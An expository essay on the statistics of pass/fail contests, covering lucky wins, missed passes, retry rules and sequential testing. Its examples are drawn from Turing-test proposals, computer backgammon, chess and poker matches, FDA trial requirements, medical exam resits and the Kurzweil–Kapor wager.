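The chance of a lucky win is easiest to find by counting failures. A machine right at the limit fails in half of all conversations, so in n rounds it fails n/2 times on average. To win, it has to fail fewer than n/4 times, which is less than half of what we would expect. A standard result called the *Chernoff bound* limits the chance of such a shortfall. If independent failures have an average total of μ, the chance that the total falls short of μ by at least a fraction δ is at most e^(−μδ²/2). With μ = n/2 and δ = 1/2:

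chance of a lucky win ≤ e^(−n/16)

(Shieber writes k for the number of rounds, which is n here.) A machine below the limit fails more often, so its chance of a lucky win is even smaller. The table compares the formula's results with Shieber's printed figures.

| Rounds | Result of the formula | Shieber's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 518 | 1 in 500 |
| 300 | 1 in 139 million | 1 in 10^10 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1.4 × 10^27 | 1 in 10^27 |

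The figure for 300 rounds is wrong by a factor of about 70. Shieber adds that at this rate we could test all of humanity and expect no false positives. At the correct rate of 1 in 139 million, we would expect about sixty among the eight billion people alive today.

His conclusion is still correct, because the formula gives only an upper limit and the true chance is far lower. A contender that passes half of all conversations will, by the exact k-of-n calculation, pass at least 75 out of 100 about once in 3.5 million contests, and at least 225 out of 300 less than once in 10^18. A designer who needs an accurate figure should use the exact calculation, which any spreadsheet can do. Chernoff's formula is more useful for showing that the error shrinks exponentially as the number of rounds grows.

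Missed passes become rarer in the same way. A contender that replies sensibly in 90% of all conversations will fall below 75 out of 100 only about once in 240,000 contests. Shieber does not insist on the 50% limit and considers a stricter one of 80%, supposing that people might manage only 85%. The method still works if the pass mark lies between the two. At 82.5%, however, the bound on lucky wins becomes e^(−n/640), so the same guarantee takes forty times as many rounds.

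The 75% pass mark would not work in Turing's three-player game, because even a perfect imitator passes only half its runs. It suits a test where the judge decides whether each conversation was sensible.

Shieber also argues that the machine with stored replies is logically possible but physically impossible. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, and so does the storage the machine would need. Shieber generously estimates that the universe can store 10^200 bits. A machine with that much storage would run out of stored replies after about 670 characters of English, or less than a minute of talk.

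#### What random sampling requires

The bound holds only if the judge draws conversations independently and at random, with every possible conversation equally likely, which no human judge does. Shieber points out that judges will use what they learned in earlier rounds to choose better questions, which could in theory make errors much rarer than the bound suggests.

Judges can also depart from random sampling in the machine's favor. If they keep to subjects that the programmers prepared for, a thousand good conversations are no evidence of how the machine would handle other subjects. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo". Only the person asking the questions knows how they were chosen, so, as Shieber notes, the transcript looks just as convincing to an outsider as an honest one.

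Holding two tests at the same time can also make them uninformative. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. Each judge has a sensible conversation with a human, the other judge, and learns nothing about the program. Block described the same trick in chess, where a novice plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

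### Backgammon and chess

Organisers of matches between people and machines have used k-of-n rules, or similar ones, for decades. On 15 July 1979 in Monte Carlo, the backgammon program BKG 9.8 beat Luigi Villa, who had just become world champion, by 7 points to 1. According to *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980), this was the first time a machine had beaten a world champion in a recognised intellectual activity. But Hans Berliner, who wrote the program, thought Villa was the better player.

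The match lasted only five games, and the program won four. Backgammon players can offer to double the stake during a game, so some games counted for two points. *Computer Backgammon* (Berliner, 1980) lists the score after each game as 2–0, 3–0, 5–0, 5–1 and 7–1.

Berliner considered the program lucky to win the third and fifth games. In the fifth, it rolled 31 points more than Villa over twelve turns each. A lead at least that large should occur by chance about 7% of the time. The lead raised the program's chance of winning to only about 20%, but it then rolled a double six and took off its last four pieces.

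In a later analysis, Berliner found that the program had missed the best play in 8 of the 73 positions where it had a choice, while Villa had made the correct play almost every time. Berliner wrote that "the dice had the final say". Bishop quotes him in *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ* as saying that beating such a champion takes luck.

Even so, the program's win was far more likely than success through random keystrokes. Paul Magriel, a former world champion who had helped with the program, gave it a 35–40% chance beforehand, and the bookmakers' odds implied about the same. Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player has about a one-in-three chance of beating a world-class player in a match to 7 points, and a much smaller chance in a match to 25.

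In a simplified calculation where every game is worth one point, a player who wins 44% of games has a 33% chance of reaching 7 points first, but only about a 20% chance of reaching 25 first. Even the longer match leaves a considerable chance of an upset between players this close in strength.

A stronger chess player can still lose a game, even though chess has no built-in element of chance. In 1968 the Scottish chess champion David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. The deciding match took place in Toronto in 1978 against Chess 4.7, the strongest program of its time. In a chess column soon afterwards, Levy (1978) reported that he drew the first game, won the next two, lost the fourth and won the fifth, for a score of 3½–1½. The match was scheduled for six games, but according to Ginger_GM in *The History of Computer Chess*, the program's team conceded the last one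 without playing.

Levy needed only to tie the match to win his bet. If the bet had been that no computer would win a single game against him, he would have lost it in the fourth game. He had been winning with a strategy of "doing nothing, but doing it very carefully". After three games he needed half a point from the remaining three, so he experimented with the sharp, calculating chess that the program played best, and lost. He then went back to his earlier strategy and won. The terms of the bet affected the result, since Levy would hardly have experimented if one loss had cost him his £1,250.

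Deep Blue's first match against Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, also shows how the result can depend on the number of wins required. The computer won the opening game, which IBM's *Deep Blue* describes as the first computer win against a reigning world champion at normal speed. Kasparov then won three games and drew two, taking the match 4–2. If one win had been enough, Deep Blue would have won the match after the first game.

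A short match is a fair way to choose a winner, but not a very accurate way to measure strength. Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. This is weak evidence that it was the stronger player, because a player facing an equally strong opponent would win at least two of three decisive games half the time. The 1996 games don't add much evidence, since IBM improved the machine before the rematch.

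### Poker, and how to remove luck

Poker depends much more on luck than chess does, so poker researchers have needed far more attempts. They have also found ways to make each attempt more informative.

*My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes a match in Pittsburgh between the program Claudico and four leading professionals. In no-limit poker, players may bet any number of their remaining chips. Each professional played 20,000 hands against the program, for a total of 80,000. The humans won by 732,713 chips. The big blind, the larger of the two compulsory bets, was 100 chips, so they won 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands.

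Ganzfried, who had helped build Claudico, calls this a relatively decisive win, but it was statistically significant at the 90% level and not at the 95% level. If the two sides had been equally good, luck would have produced a margin this large between 5% and 10% of the time, even after 80,000 hands.

The organisers had already removed some of the luck by *duplicate scoring*. They paired the professionals and dealt both members of each pair the same hands with the sides swapped, so that one professional held the cards that the program held against the other. If a professional with two aces wins $5,000 from the program's two kings, but the program wins $10,000 with the aces against the professional's partner, the program has done better with the same cards. The combined result counts in the program's favour, even though the professional's win looked like good play.

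Brown and Sandholm (2017) report that their program Libratus beat four top professionals, who were playing for a $200,000 prize pool, over 120,000 hands in 20 days. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The result was significant at the 99.98% level, meaning that luck alone would produce it in about one of every 5,000 matches between equal sides.

The longer match explains only part of the difference between Libratus's result and Claudico's. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so 50% more hands cut it by only about 18%. Libratus's margin was also 60% larger. If the hands in both matches were equally variable, its margin was about twice as large as Claudico's relative to random error.

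Earlier matches were much too short to give such evidence. In 2007 the program Polaris played four duplicate matches of 500 hands each against professionals at limit poker, where the size of bets is fixed. According to Ganzfried, it won one, tied one and lost two. Polaris would have passed a test that required only one win, but it lost the contest. An improved version came out ahead in 2008, with three wins, two losses and a tie. If the two sides were equally good, the program would still win at least three of five untied matches half the time.

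Playing 120,000 hands takes a long time. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) notes that the Libratus match kept four professionals busy from morning to evening for 20 days. A faster method is to estimate how much luck affected each hand and subtract that amount from the result. *AIVAT* (2016) introduced the best-known way of doing this. When a card is dealt, the method compares the estimated value of the new position with the average over all the cards that could have been dealt. If the card was better than average for a player, the method deducts the difference from that player's result.

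It makes the same correction for the program's own random choices, because researchers know how likely the program was to make each one. It also uses the fact that opponents cannot see the program's cards and would have acted the same way whatever it held. A single hand therefore provides information about many hands the program could have held.

These corrections average out to zero, so rough estimates remove less of the luck but don't bias the adjusted score towards either side. In tests, the method cut the typical random deviation to about a third of its original size, so a tenth as many hands give equally strong evidence. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) found a similar reduction of 68% in a million games that a program played against itself. Newer versions do better. In *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at poker, 5,000 adjusted hands were about as precise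 as 150,000 unadjusted ones.

A contest designer can remove luck from each attempt instead of adding attempts or raising k. This separates able contenders from unable ones more clearly, so the contest needs fewer attempts. The contest must have a score, however, because a jury that only says "human" or "machine" gives the designer nothing to adjust.

### Two trials for a new drug

Drug regulators must also choose how many successes to require, with much higher stakes. A manufacturer runs a trial to show that its drug works, but an ineffective drug sometimes passes because the patients who took it happened to do better. In 1962 the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to demand substantial evidence that a drug works. According to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, the agency took this to mean two adequate and well-controlled trials.

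Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, give the statistical reason for requiring two successes. A useless substance has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck, so about 250 of 10,000 such substances would pass. Only about 6 would pass two trials, because they would have to be "lucky twice", and 2.5% of 2.5% is 0.0625%.

This is the every-time rule with n = 2, and as usual it makes effective drugs more likely to fail. If an effective drug has a 90% chance of succeeding in each trial, it has only an 81% chance of succeeding in both. The calculation also assumes that the company runs exactly two trials. If it runs five and needs any two to succeed, a useless drug has a 0.59% chance of passing, nearly ten times as high as with exactly two trials. The regulator therefore needs to know how many trials failed as well as how many succeeded.

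Another option is to run one trial with as many patients as the two combined and hold it to the stricter luck rate of 0.0625%. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the drug that had an 81% chance of passing two trials would have about a 91% chance of passing the larger one. Pooling the patients works better because a strong result in one half can make up for a narrow failure in the other. The advantage of separate trials is that a mistake at one hospital or by one research team is unlikely to affect both.

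In a February 2026 article, Prasad and Makary, then senior FDA officials, announced that the agency's new default would be one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence. Confirmatory evidence can include laboratory work on how the drug acts, animal studies, results from related drugs or diseases, data from ordinary medical practice, or a second trial. The article does not set a stricter limit on the chance that an ineffective drug passes the single trial by luck.

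The change is smaller than it sounds. *One and Done*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains that the law had not required two trials since 1997, when Congress allowed approval based on one trial with confirmatory evidence. Most cancer drug approvals were already based on single trials. The agency may still ask for two if it is unclear how a drug works, or if the trial measured only a short-term or indirect outcome or had some other weakness.

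Prasad and Makary argue that requiring more trials offers little protection if the trials are poorly designed. If two trials both compare a new drug with an outdated treatment, both can succeed for the same bad reason. This is a sound point about attempts that are not independent, but it supports better trials rather than fewer. Their stronger argument is that other evidence can now provide much of the assurance of a second trial, which would cost an estimated $30–150 million. Whether it does so for a particular drug depends on the quality of that evidence, and nobody can state its chance of producing a lucky pass as a simple figure like 2.5%.

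*Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials were also concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy, which appeared in a medical journal instead of an official policy document. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* adds the objection that for diseases that affect very large numbers of people, such as diabetes, even a large, well-run trial may not reveal all of a drug's benefits and risks.

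## Who may ask for another attempt, and when does the contest end?

A k-of-n rule keeps lucky wins rare only if n is fixed. In the earlier example, a contender that passes 30% of its attempts wins a six-out-of-ten contest 4.7% of the time. If its makers may repeat the contest after every loss and stop after a win, the once-is-enough rule applies again, with each contest counting as one attempt. Their chance of a lucky win rises to 13.5% with up to three contests and 62% with up to twenty.

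Making the test stricter only delays this. The same contender passes ten out of ten about once in 170,000 contests, but if the test is automated and the makers can run it day and night, they have an even chance of a win within about 117,000 contests. *Error Rates in Competency Testing When Test Retaking Is Permitted* (Huynh, 1990) shows more generally that if candidates may keep retaking a test, then under fairly broad conditions the chance that an able candidate never passes is zero and the chance that an unable one eventually passes is one, so the test measures only persistence.

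A contest needs a *stopping rule*, which sets when attempts end and who may ask for another. If only the contender may ask, they can try again after an unlucky failure and stop after a lucky pass. Bertola (2024), in *Retake opportunities, pass probabilities and preparation for exams*, compares this to rejecting a positive COVID test and retesting until a result is negative. Repeating an exam would even out luck if everybody had to do it, but a student who has passed by luck doesn't sit the next exam, where bad luck might have corrected the result.

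If only the opponents may ask for another contest, the bias reverses. An able contender that passes 70% of its attempts has an 85% chance of winning a contest that requires at least six passes in ten. If the judges can demand two more contests and the contender has to win all three, its chance falls to 61%.

### Better or just luckier?

Examinations provide the best evidence about retries, because thousands of people resit them and the examiners keep the marks. To become members of the Royal Colleges of Physicians in the UK, doctors had to pass two written examinations, Parts 1 and 2, and a clinical examination with real patients. From 1999 the colleges let them resit each part as often as they liked. *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions* (McManus and Ludka, 2012) analysed the results from 2002 to 2010, which included 70,856 attempts at Part 1 by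 39,335 candidates.

Two candidates each made 26 attempts at Part 1, but this was rare. Of the 10,951 doctors who passed all three parts, 37% needed only the minimum of three attempts and half needed no more than four, though one needed 35. Only 2.8% needed more than six attempts at any one part, so the limit of six that the medical regulator was considering would have stopped very few of them.

McManus and Ludka wanted to know whether candidates who passed a resit had become better or just luckier. They treated each mark as the candidate's true ability at the exam plus a random deviation, such as a question on a disease the candidate happened to have studied. Candidates who fail have, on average, been slightly unlucky, so their next marks tend to rise even if they learn nothing. The researchers therefore estimated each candidate's underlying progress from all the available marks, using this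 curve:

ability at attempt n = m − (m − s) × e^(b(n − 1))

Here s is the candidate's starting level, m is the highest level the candidate can approach, and b, which is normally negative, sets how fast the gap between them closes. For Part 1, s averaged 4.6 percentage points below the pass mark, m averaged 9.8 points above it, and b averaged −0.318. A candidate with these values closes about 27% of the remaining gap at each resit and is above the pass mark by the third attempt. Candidates were still measurably improving at their tenth attempt at Part 1, their sixth at the clinical examination and their fourth at Part 2.

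So most resit passes probably do reflect some learning. But candidates differed widely, and the fitted values imply that for about a fifth of those taking Part 1, the highest level they could reach was below the pass mark, so they could pass only by luck. In one version of the model, chance typically moves a score up or down by about 4.5 points. A candidate stuck five points below the pass mark would then have a 13% chance of passing each time, and a 75% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

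Passing after many attempts doesn't prove that luck was responsible. McManus and Ludka mention Cha Sa-soon, a South Korean woman who passed the written part of the driving test on her 950th attempt. The test had forty questions and a pass mark of 60%. If each question had four possible answers, somebody guessing at random would get the required 24 or more right about once in 354,000 tests. (The paper's figure of 1 in 1.7 million is the chance of at least 25.) Somebody who only guessed would therefore have just a 0.3% chance, approximately, of passing within 950 attempts. Newspapers also reported that her scores had gradually risen.

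#### Repeats in a test with several parts

Medical students at Heidelberg University had to pass two written exams and a practical one to complete a group of subjects, but they could repeat each exam twice, so they needed only one pass in three attempts at each. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, used the marks of 147 students to estimate how often this procedure gives the wrong result.

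Only 2.32% of the students were below the standard in at least one subject. Without repeats, 17% of them would pass all three exams, which is 0.40% of all students. With repeats, 53% of them would pass, which is 1.24% of all students. The repeats also help able students, whose failure rate falls from 3.5% to 0.23%.

The estimate assumes that students learn nothing between attempts, which Möltner and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. In practice, some students who were below the standard at first would reach it before they passed. The calculation shows the effect of the repeats alone, which give students who don't study a roughly even chance of passing a fairly strict test.

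### Ways to limit retries

The table shows the effect of a stopping rule on the two contenders from the six-out-of-ten contest, who pass 30% and 70% of their attempts. It assumes that a contender who loses a contest of ten attempts always asks for another if the rules allow it.

| Rule | Unable contender wins | Able contender loses |
|---|---|---|
| One contest, six passes required | 4.7% | 15.0% |
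| Up to three contests, six passes required each time | 13.5% | 0.3% |
| Up to three contests, requiring six, then seven, then eight | 5.9% | 3.2% |
| Up to three contests, 60% required over all attempts so far | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| No limit, six passes required each time | 100% | 0% |

#### A cap on attempts

A cap on attempts is the simplest remedy. It limits lucky passes without preventing them, and each attempt it removes makes missed passes more common. Burr, Morrison and colleagues (2018) report in *When another assessment attempt is bad for progress* that Cambridge allowed no resits of its Tripos examinations, while the Karolinska Institute in Sweden allowed up to six. The Chinese imperial examinations had no cap, but candidates could try only once every three years, which allowed about ten attempts in thirty years.

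McManus and Ludka call a fixed cap irrational because the chance of a lucky pass starts to grow at the second attempt, and nothing special happens at the seventh. Most people who pass a resit do so at their second or third attempt, where a cap of six has no effect. This makes any particular cap somewhat arbitrary, but it isn't a good argument against having one. If a contender has a luck rate of 5%, a cap of four keeps its chance of a lucky pass below 19%, while without a cap it is certain to pass eventually.

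McLachlan's *Likelihood of examination success relating to exam re-sits, timing and frequency*, a review for the body that oversaw medical training in England, recommends allowing four attempts, then requiring at least a year of training before allowing at most two more. The training makes a later pass more likely to reflect real improvement. In a contest between machines and people, an equivalent rule would require evidence of a substantial change to the machine before its makers may enter it again.

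#### A higher pass mark for each retry

McManus and Ludka would prefer a pass mark that rises with each attempt and perhaps depends on how badly the candidate failed before. In the table, raising the requirement from six to seven and then eight removes most of the extra lucky wins, and the able contender still loses much less often than in a single contest.

The educational researcher Jason Millman discussed such pass marks in 1989, and McLachlan reports his figures for a fixed pass mark. A candidate whose true score is 5% below the required level has a 15% chance of passing the first time, but an 80% chance of passing within ten attempts. The once-is-enough formula gives the same 80% for a luck rate of 15%. A candidate exactly at the required level has a more than 90% chance of passing within four attempts.

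McLachlan also describes a simulation by Clauser and Nungester, published in 2001, in which a fairly reliable test had a false positive rate of 20%. The rate doubled after two resits. If every unable candidate had the same independent 20% chance of passing on each attempt, it would have reached 49%. The rate rises less when candidates differ in their chances, as it did with the company's mixed designs.

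Burr and colleagues also want higher pass marks for resits. They cite results from two medical schools where students failed 5.9% of first assessments but only 6.6% of resits, even though those taking the resits were a weaker group. The results don't show how much of this was due to learning, luck or easier exams. McLachlan expects candidates to object that two people could take the same paper on the same day and get the same mark, yet only one would pass. This objection is weaker in a prize contest, where the organisers can publish the rising requirement before anyone enters.

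#### A cost per attempt

A fee can change who enters, though it doesn't change the chance of passing an attempt. Suppose the prize for winning the six-out-of-ten contest is $10,000. One entry is then worth about $470 on average to the unable contender and about $8,500 to the able one. A $1,000 fee should deter only the unable contender, if both know their chances and care only about the prize. If the fee is below $470, the unable contender has as good a reason to enter after fifty losses as it had at the start. A company that wants publicity, or wrongly believes its machine is able, may pay far more than $470.

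Bertola calculates how retakes and the time they take might affect students' preparation. In the model, a strong student for whom passing is worth 100 days of work prepares until the chance of passing is about 96% if only one attempt is allowed. If five attempts are allowed, each takes a day, and the student can study between them, the student first tries with only about a 20% chance of passing. If each attempt takes three days instead, that chance rises to about 40% and the average number of attempts falls from 2.8 to 2.1.

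These figures come from a model with chosen values, not from records of real students. They suggest that a moderate cost reduces frivolous attempts but doesn't make students prepare as much as they would for a single attempt. At the moderate cost, students who pass had, on average, only about a 49% chance of passing on the attempt they passed, compared with 46% at the lower cost.

#### Averaging all attempts

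When earlier failures stay in the score, a lucky retry has to make up for them. In the table, a contender that wins five of its first ten attempts needs seven of the next ten to reach 60% overall. Lucky wins rise only from 4.7% in a single contest to 4.9%, while missed passes fall from 15% to 3.7%. Counting all the attempts together is much better than allowing three separate contests with the same pass mark.

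The disadvantage of averaging is that old failures still count against a contender that has really improved. McLachlan objects that some candidates would fail because of a previous test, despite doing well enough on the current one. Averaging is fairest when the contender's ability stays the same, as with an unchanged program. There is a good case for starting a new count after a real redesign, but the organisers should decide beforehand what qualifies as a redesign.

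Burr and colleagues would prefer many smaller assessments, with the results counted together, to one decisive exam with resits. In a contest, this would mean making every contender complete thirty attempts. If 16 passes are enough to win, the unable contender wins 0.6% of the time and the able one loses 1.7%. That is better than every rule in the table, but even a contender that passes its first ten attempts has to make all thirty.

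#### Registering attempts beforehand

All these remedies fail if a contender can hide its failures. Registration means announcing each attempt before anyone knows the result and publishing the result whatever it is. The chance of a lucky or missed pass at any attempt stays the same, but other people can count the attempts and apply the right formula. For this reason, leading medical journals have generally refused since 2005 to publish trials unless their sponsors registered them before enrolling patients.

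Kannan, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Best vs. All*, study the same problem in American college admissions, where some colleges require all of an applicant's test scores and others consider only the best. In their model, some students can afford to take the test twice and others only once. Suppose the test classifies each student correctly 80% of the time. If the college sees only the best result, a weak student who can take the test twice gets in 36% of the time instead of 20%, and a strong one 96% instead of 80%. Considering only the best score therefore produces more lucky passes but also fewer missed ones, and only for students who can afford to retake the test.

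In the model, if students have to report every score, the college decides on the first score alone, so a second attempt brings no advantage. The college also makes better decisions overall. These results depend on students being unable to hide a score. A company testing a machine in its own laboratory can easily hide one, so an organiser who wants a complete record probably needs to run the tests or have access to the company's logs.

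### Why a prosecutor gets only one acquittal

Criminal law limits repeat attempts much more strictly than most examinations do. If we treat the prosecution as the contender and a conviction as a pass, convicting an innocent person is a lucky pass and acquitting a guilty one is a missed pass. The US Constitution forbids putting a person "twice in jeopardy" for the same offence, so the prosecution cannot try again after an acquittal.

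The best-known explanation of this rule is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Green v. United States* (1957). Everett Green stood trial for arson and for the murder of a woman who died in the fire. The jury could have convicted him of first-degree murder but chose second-degree murder. He appealed, and a higher court overturned the murder conviction for lack of evidence. Prosecutors then tried him for first-degree murder again. The second jury convicted him, and he received the mandatory death sentence.

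The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It treated the first jury's decision as an acquittal on the more serious charge, and held that Green's appeal against the lesser one had not reopened it. The Court reasoned that the state, with "all its resources and power", must not make repeated attempts to convict someone. Repeated trials impose expense, anxiety and embarrassment on the defendant, and make it more likely that an innocent person will eventually be found guilty. If each jury had a 5% chance of convicting an innocent defendant, three independent trials would raise the chance of at least one conviction to 14%.

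The rule also generally prevents a judge or prosecutor from ending a jury trial because an acquittal looks likely and then starting again with new jurors. The state can try the defendant again if the jury cannot agree, or if the defendant successfully appeals against a conviction on the same charge, but not after an acquittal.

An acquittal stands even if it seems clearly wrong. This rule lets some guilty people go free to protect defendants, whereas a medical school that refused all resits would lose many competent doctors. A contest designer must also choose between allowing more lucky wins and rejecting more people who deserve to pass, and a strict ban on retries makes most sense where a lucky win would do serious and irreversible harm.

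### Checking the score before the end

A contender can also profit from luck without asking for a new contest, if it may watch the score and stop when the result looks good. Suppose two poker players are equally good, and a statistical test at the end of their match would wrongly declare one of them better 5% of the time. If the organisers apply the same test at several equally spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false declaration rises:

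| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 24.8% |

Five separate matches would give a 22.6% chance of at least one false result. Checking the same match five times gives a smaller chance because each check includes all the earlier hands, so the results are closely related. But if the match has no fixed end and the organisers keep checking, a false result is eventually certain, as with unlimited retries.

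The organisers could wait until the end before testing, but this can be wasteful when one side is obviously better. They can stop early without increasing the overall error rate if they set stricter limits for each look. (Whether the stopping rule also changes what the evidence means is a separate dispute.)

#### Dividing the error allowance in advance

The organisers choose the overall chance of a false result they will accept, say 5%, and the number of times they will look at the results, say five. They then divide the 5% among the looks and stop only if the result is significant at the stricter level set for that look. The simplest division, Bonferroni's, allows 1% at each look. It is stricter than necessary because it counts false results at different looks separately, even though they often occur in the same matches.

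Two well-known designs take this overlap into account. The *Pocock design* uses the same level at every look, while the *O'Brien–Fleming design* starts with a very strict level and relaxes it. Both keep the overall chance at 5%:

| Look | Bonferroni | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
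| 5 | 1% | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Pocock's design makes it easier to stop early, but a moderately better player who hasn't won by the last look then has to meet a significance level of 1.6% instead of 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming design ends the match at the first look only if the lead is enormous, but its final level is almost as lenient as in a match without early looks, so it causes few additional missed passes.

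The same idea works for retries, even if their number is unlimited. The organisers can allow a luck rate of 2.5% at the first attempt and 1.25% at the second, then keep halving it at each later one. These chances never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts the contender makes. This is a precise version of the rising pass mark that McManus and Ludka recommend. The pass mark has to keep rising. If it levelled off, each further attempt would add the same chance of a lucky pass, and the total would grow without limit. Able contenders also find later attempts harder, unless the organisers make those attempts longer and more accurate.

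#### A test that can stop at any time

Some tests remain valid even if nobody plans in advance when to check the results or when to stop. They work like a bet against the claim that the contender is unable. Suppose, as before, that an unable contender passes at most 30% of its attempts and an able one passes 70%. The organisers start with an imaginary stake of one unit, then multiply it by 7/3 after each pass and by 3/7 after each fail.

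If the contender passes exactly 30% of the time, the average factor is 0.3 × 7/3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 1, so the bet is fair and the stake stays the same on average. If the contender passes less often, the stake shrinks on average. A large stake is therefore evidence that the contender passes more than 30% of its attempts. Statisticians call the size of the stake when the test stops an *e-value*.

*Ville's inequality* limits how often luck can produce a large stake. If the starting stake is one unit and the bet is fair or unfavourable, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. If a gambler who always stops on reaching 20 got there more than 5% of the time, they would finish with more than 20 × 5% = 1 unit on average, which is impossible without a favourable edge. The limit covers the whole sequence, so the organisers may check the stake after every attempt.

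Suppose the contender passes twice, fails once and then passes three times. The stake goes from 1 to 2.3, 5.4, 2.3, 5.4, 12.7 and 29.6. It is now above 20, so the organisers can stop and declare a win. A pass and a fail cancel out, so the stake depends only on how many more passes than fails the contender has. It first exceeds 20 when that difference is four.

Under the resulting rule, the contender wins as soon as its passes outnumber its failures by four. A contender that passes 30% of its attempts has a (3/7)^4, or 3.4%, chance of ever winning, even with unlimited attempts. One that passes 70% is certain to win eventually and needs ten attempts on average. With a limit of twenty attempts, it still wins 92% of the time. In the fixed contest of ten attempts, the same two contenders won 4.7% and 85% of the time.

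The guarantee doesn't require independent attempts, but the unable contender's chance of passing the next attempt must not exceed 30%, whatever has happened before. If a trick raises that chance to 40%, the contender has about a 20% chance of eventually leading by four, and at 50% the contender is certain to do so. Organisers who aren't sure how well an unable contender might do should therefore choose a higher figure than 30%, and accept that able contenders will need more attempts.

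The contender must also be unable to erase a losing run. If a company can abandon a shrinking stake and start again with a full unit, each new start has up to a 3.4% chance of a lucky win, and twenty starts have up to about a 50% chance of producing at least one. The same happens if it enters twenty different machines with a full unit each. To keep the overall limit at 5%, the organisers can divide a single unit among the twenty machines, so that each begins with a twentieth and must multiply it by 400 to reach 20.

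## Worked example: the Kurzweil–Kapor wager on the Turing test

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a $20,000 bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil predicted that one would, and Kapor predicted that none would (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The money will go to charity, either to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins or to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

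Kurzweil and Kapor wrote unusually careful rules for their bet, but they did not specify how many times the computer has to pass. Depending on that number, the same mediocre machine could be very likely or very unlikely to win the bet for Kurzweil.

### The rules

Turing had left many details of a real test open, so Kurzweil and Kapor had to settle them. Kurzweil recalls in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (2014) that this took months, and that even defining "machine" and "human" was difficult. He published the details they agreed on in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002).

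The basic unit is a *trial*, which corresponds to one attempt. It involves a computer, three judges and three human *foils*, who answer the judges' questions in as human a way as they can. Each judge interviews each of these four candidates for two hours by text message, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer then has to pass two tests:

- **The vote.** Each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine. The computer passes if at least two of the three judges take it for a human.
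- **The rank test.** Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer passes if its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two or more of the foils. (A candidate ranked 1, 3 and 4 has a median rank of 3.)

A *session* consists of at least three trials. Kurzweil, the Long Now Foundation or a member of the committee that runs the test may call a session before the final one in 2029, and whoever calls it chooses the computer. If Kurzweil or a committee member calls it, they must also provide or raise the money. The foundation need not hold more than two early sessions if it finds that more would be too burdensome. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test before the end of 2029, and otherwise Kapor wins.

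### Why each man expected to win

Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that people think and talk as they do because they have bodies, feelings and a lifetime of experience. Much of what they know is *tacit*, meaning that nobody has put it into words. A machine that learned from books would miss it, so a clever judge could expose the machine by asking about ordinary human experience.

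Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing exponentially, and scientists to learn enough about the brain to reproduce its methods. In his *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”* (2002), he agreed that most experience is not book learning, but thought that machines would also learn by dealing with people. He accepted that responding well to emotion is the hardest thing people do, but saw no reason why engineers could not reproduce it, since the brain does it. Language models have since got further by learning from text than Kapor thought possible, and without the detailed brain scans that Kurzweil expected to guide engineers.

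Kapor and Kurzweil disagreed about machines but mostly agreed about judges. Kapor thought a smart judge would catch any machine without human experience. Kurzweil wrote that no set of tricks could get a machine through a properly designed test without human-level intelligence. Both in effect assumed that the luck rate is close to zero. If they were right, the missing number hardly matters, because a machine that fools each judge only 1% of the time has about a 0.3% chance of winning the vote at least once in nine trials.

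### How many trials must the computer pass?

The rules define a pass by the votes and rankings at the end of one set of interviews, and Kurzweil wins if a computer passes "as described above". Read literally, this means that a single successful trial at any time would settle the bet.

But if one pass is enough, it is hard to see why a session needs at least three trials, since the extra trials only give the computer more chances. Requiring three would make more sense if the two men wanted the computer to pass a majority of the trials or all of them, but they wrote down neither rule. The terms can therefore plausibly be read as requiring the computer to pass any one trial, two of the three trials in a session, or all three.

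To compare them, suppose that each judge has a chance q of taking an incapable computer for a human. The vote is a k-of-n rule with k = 2 and n = 3, so if the judges decide independently:

chance of winning the vote in one trial = 3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³

For q = 30%, the level in Turing's forecast, the computer has a 21.6% chance of passing a trial. Two early sessions and the final one, with three trials each, make nine trials. If passing any one trial is enough to win the bet, the computer's chance of winning is 1 − (1 − 0.216)^9, or 89%. If it must pass at least two of the three trials in a session, its chance is 12.0% in one session and 32% in at least one of the three sessions. If it must pass all three, the figures are 1.0% and 3%.

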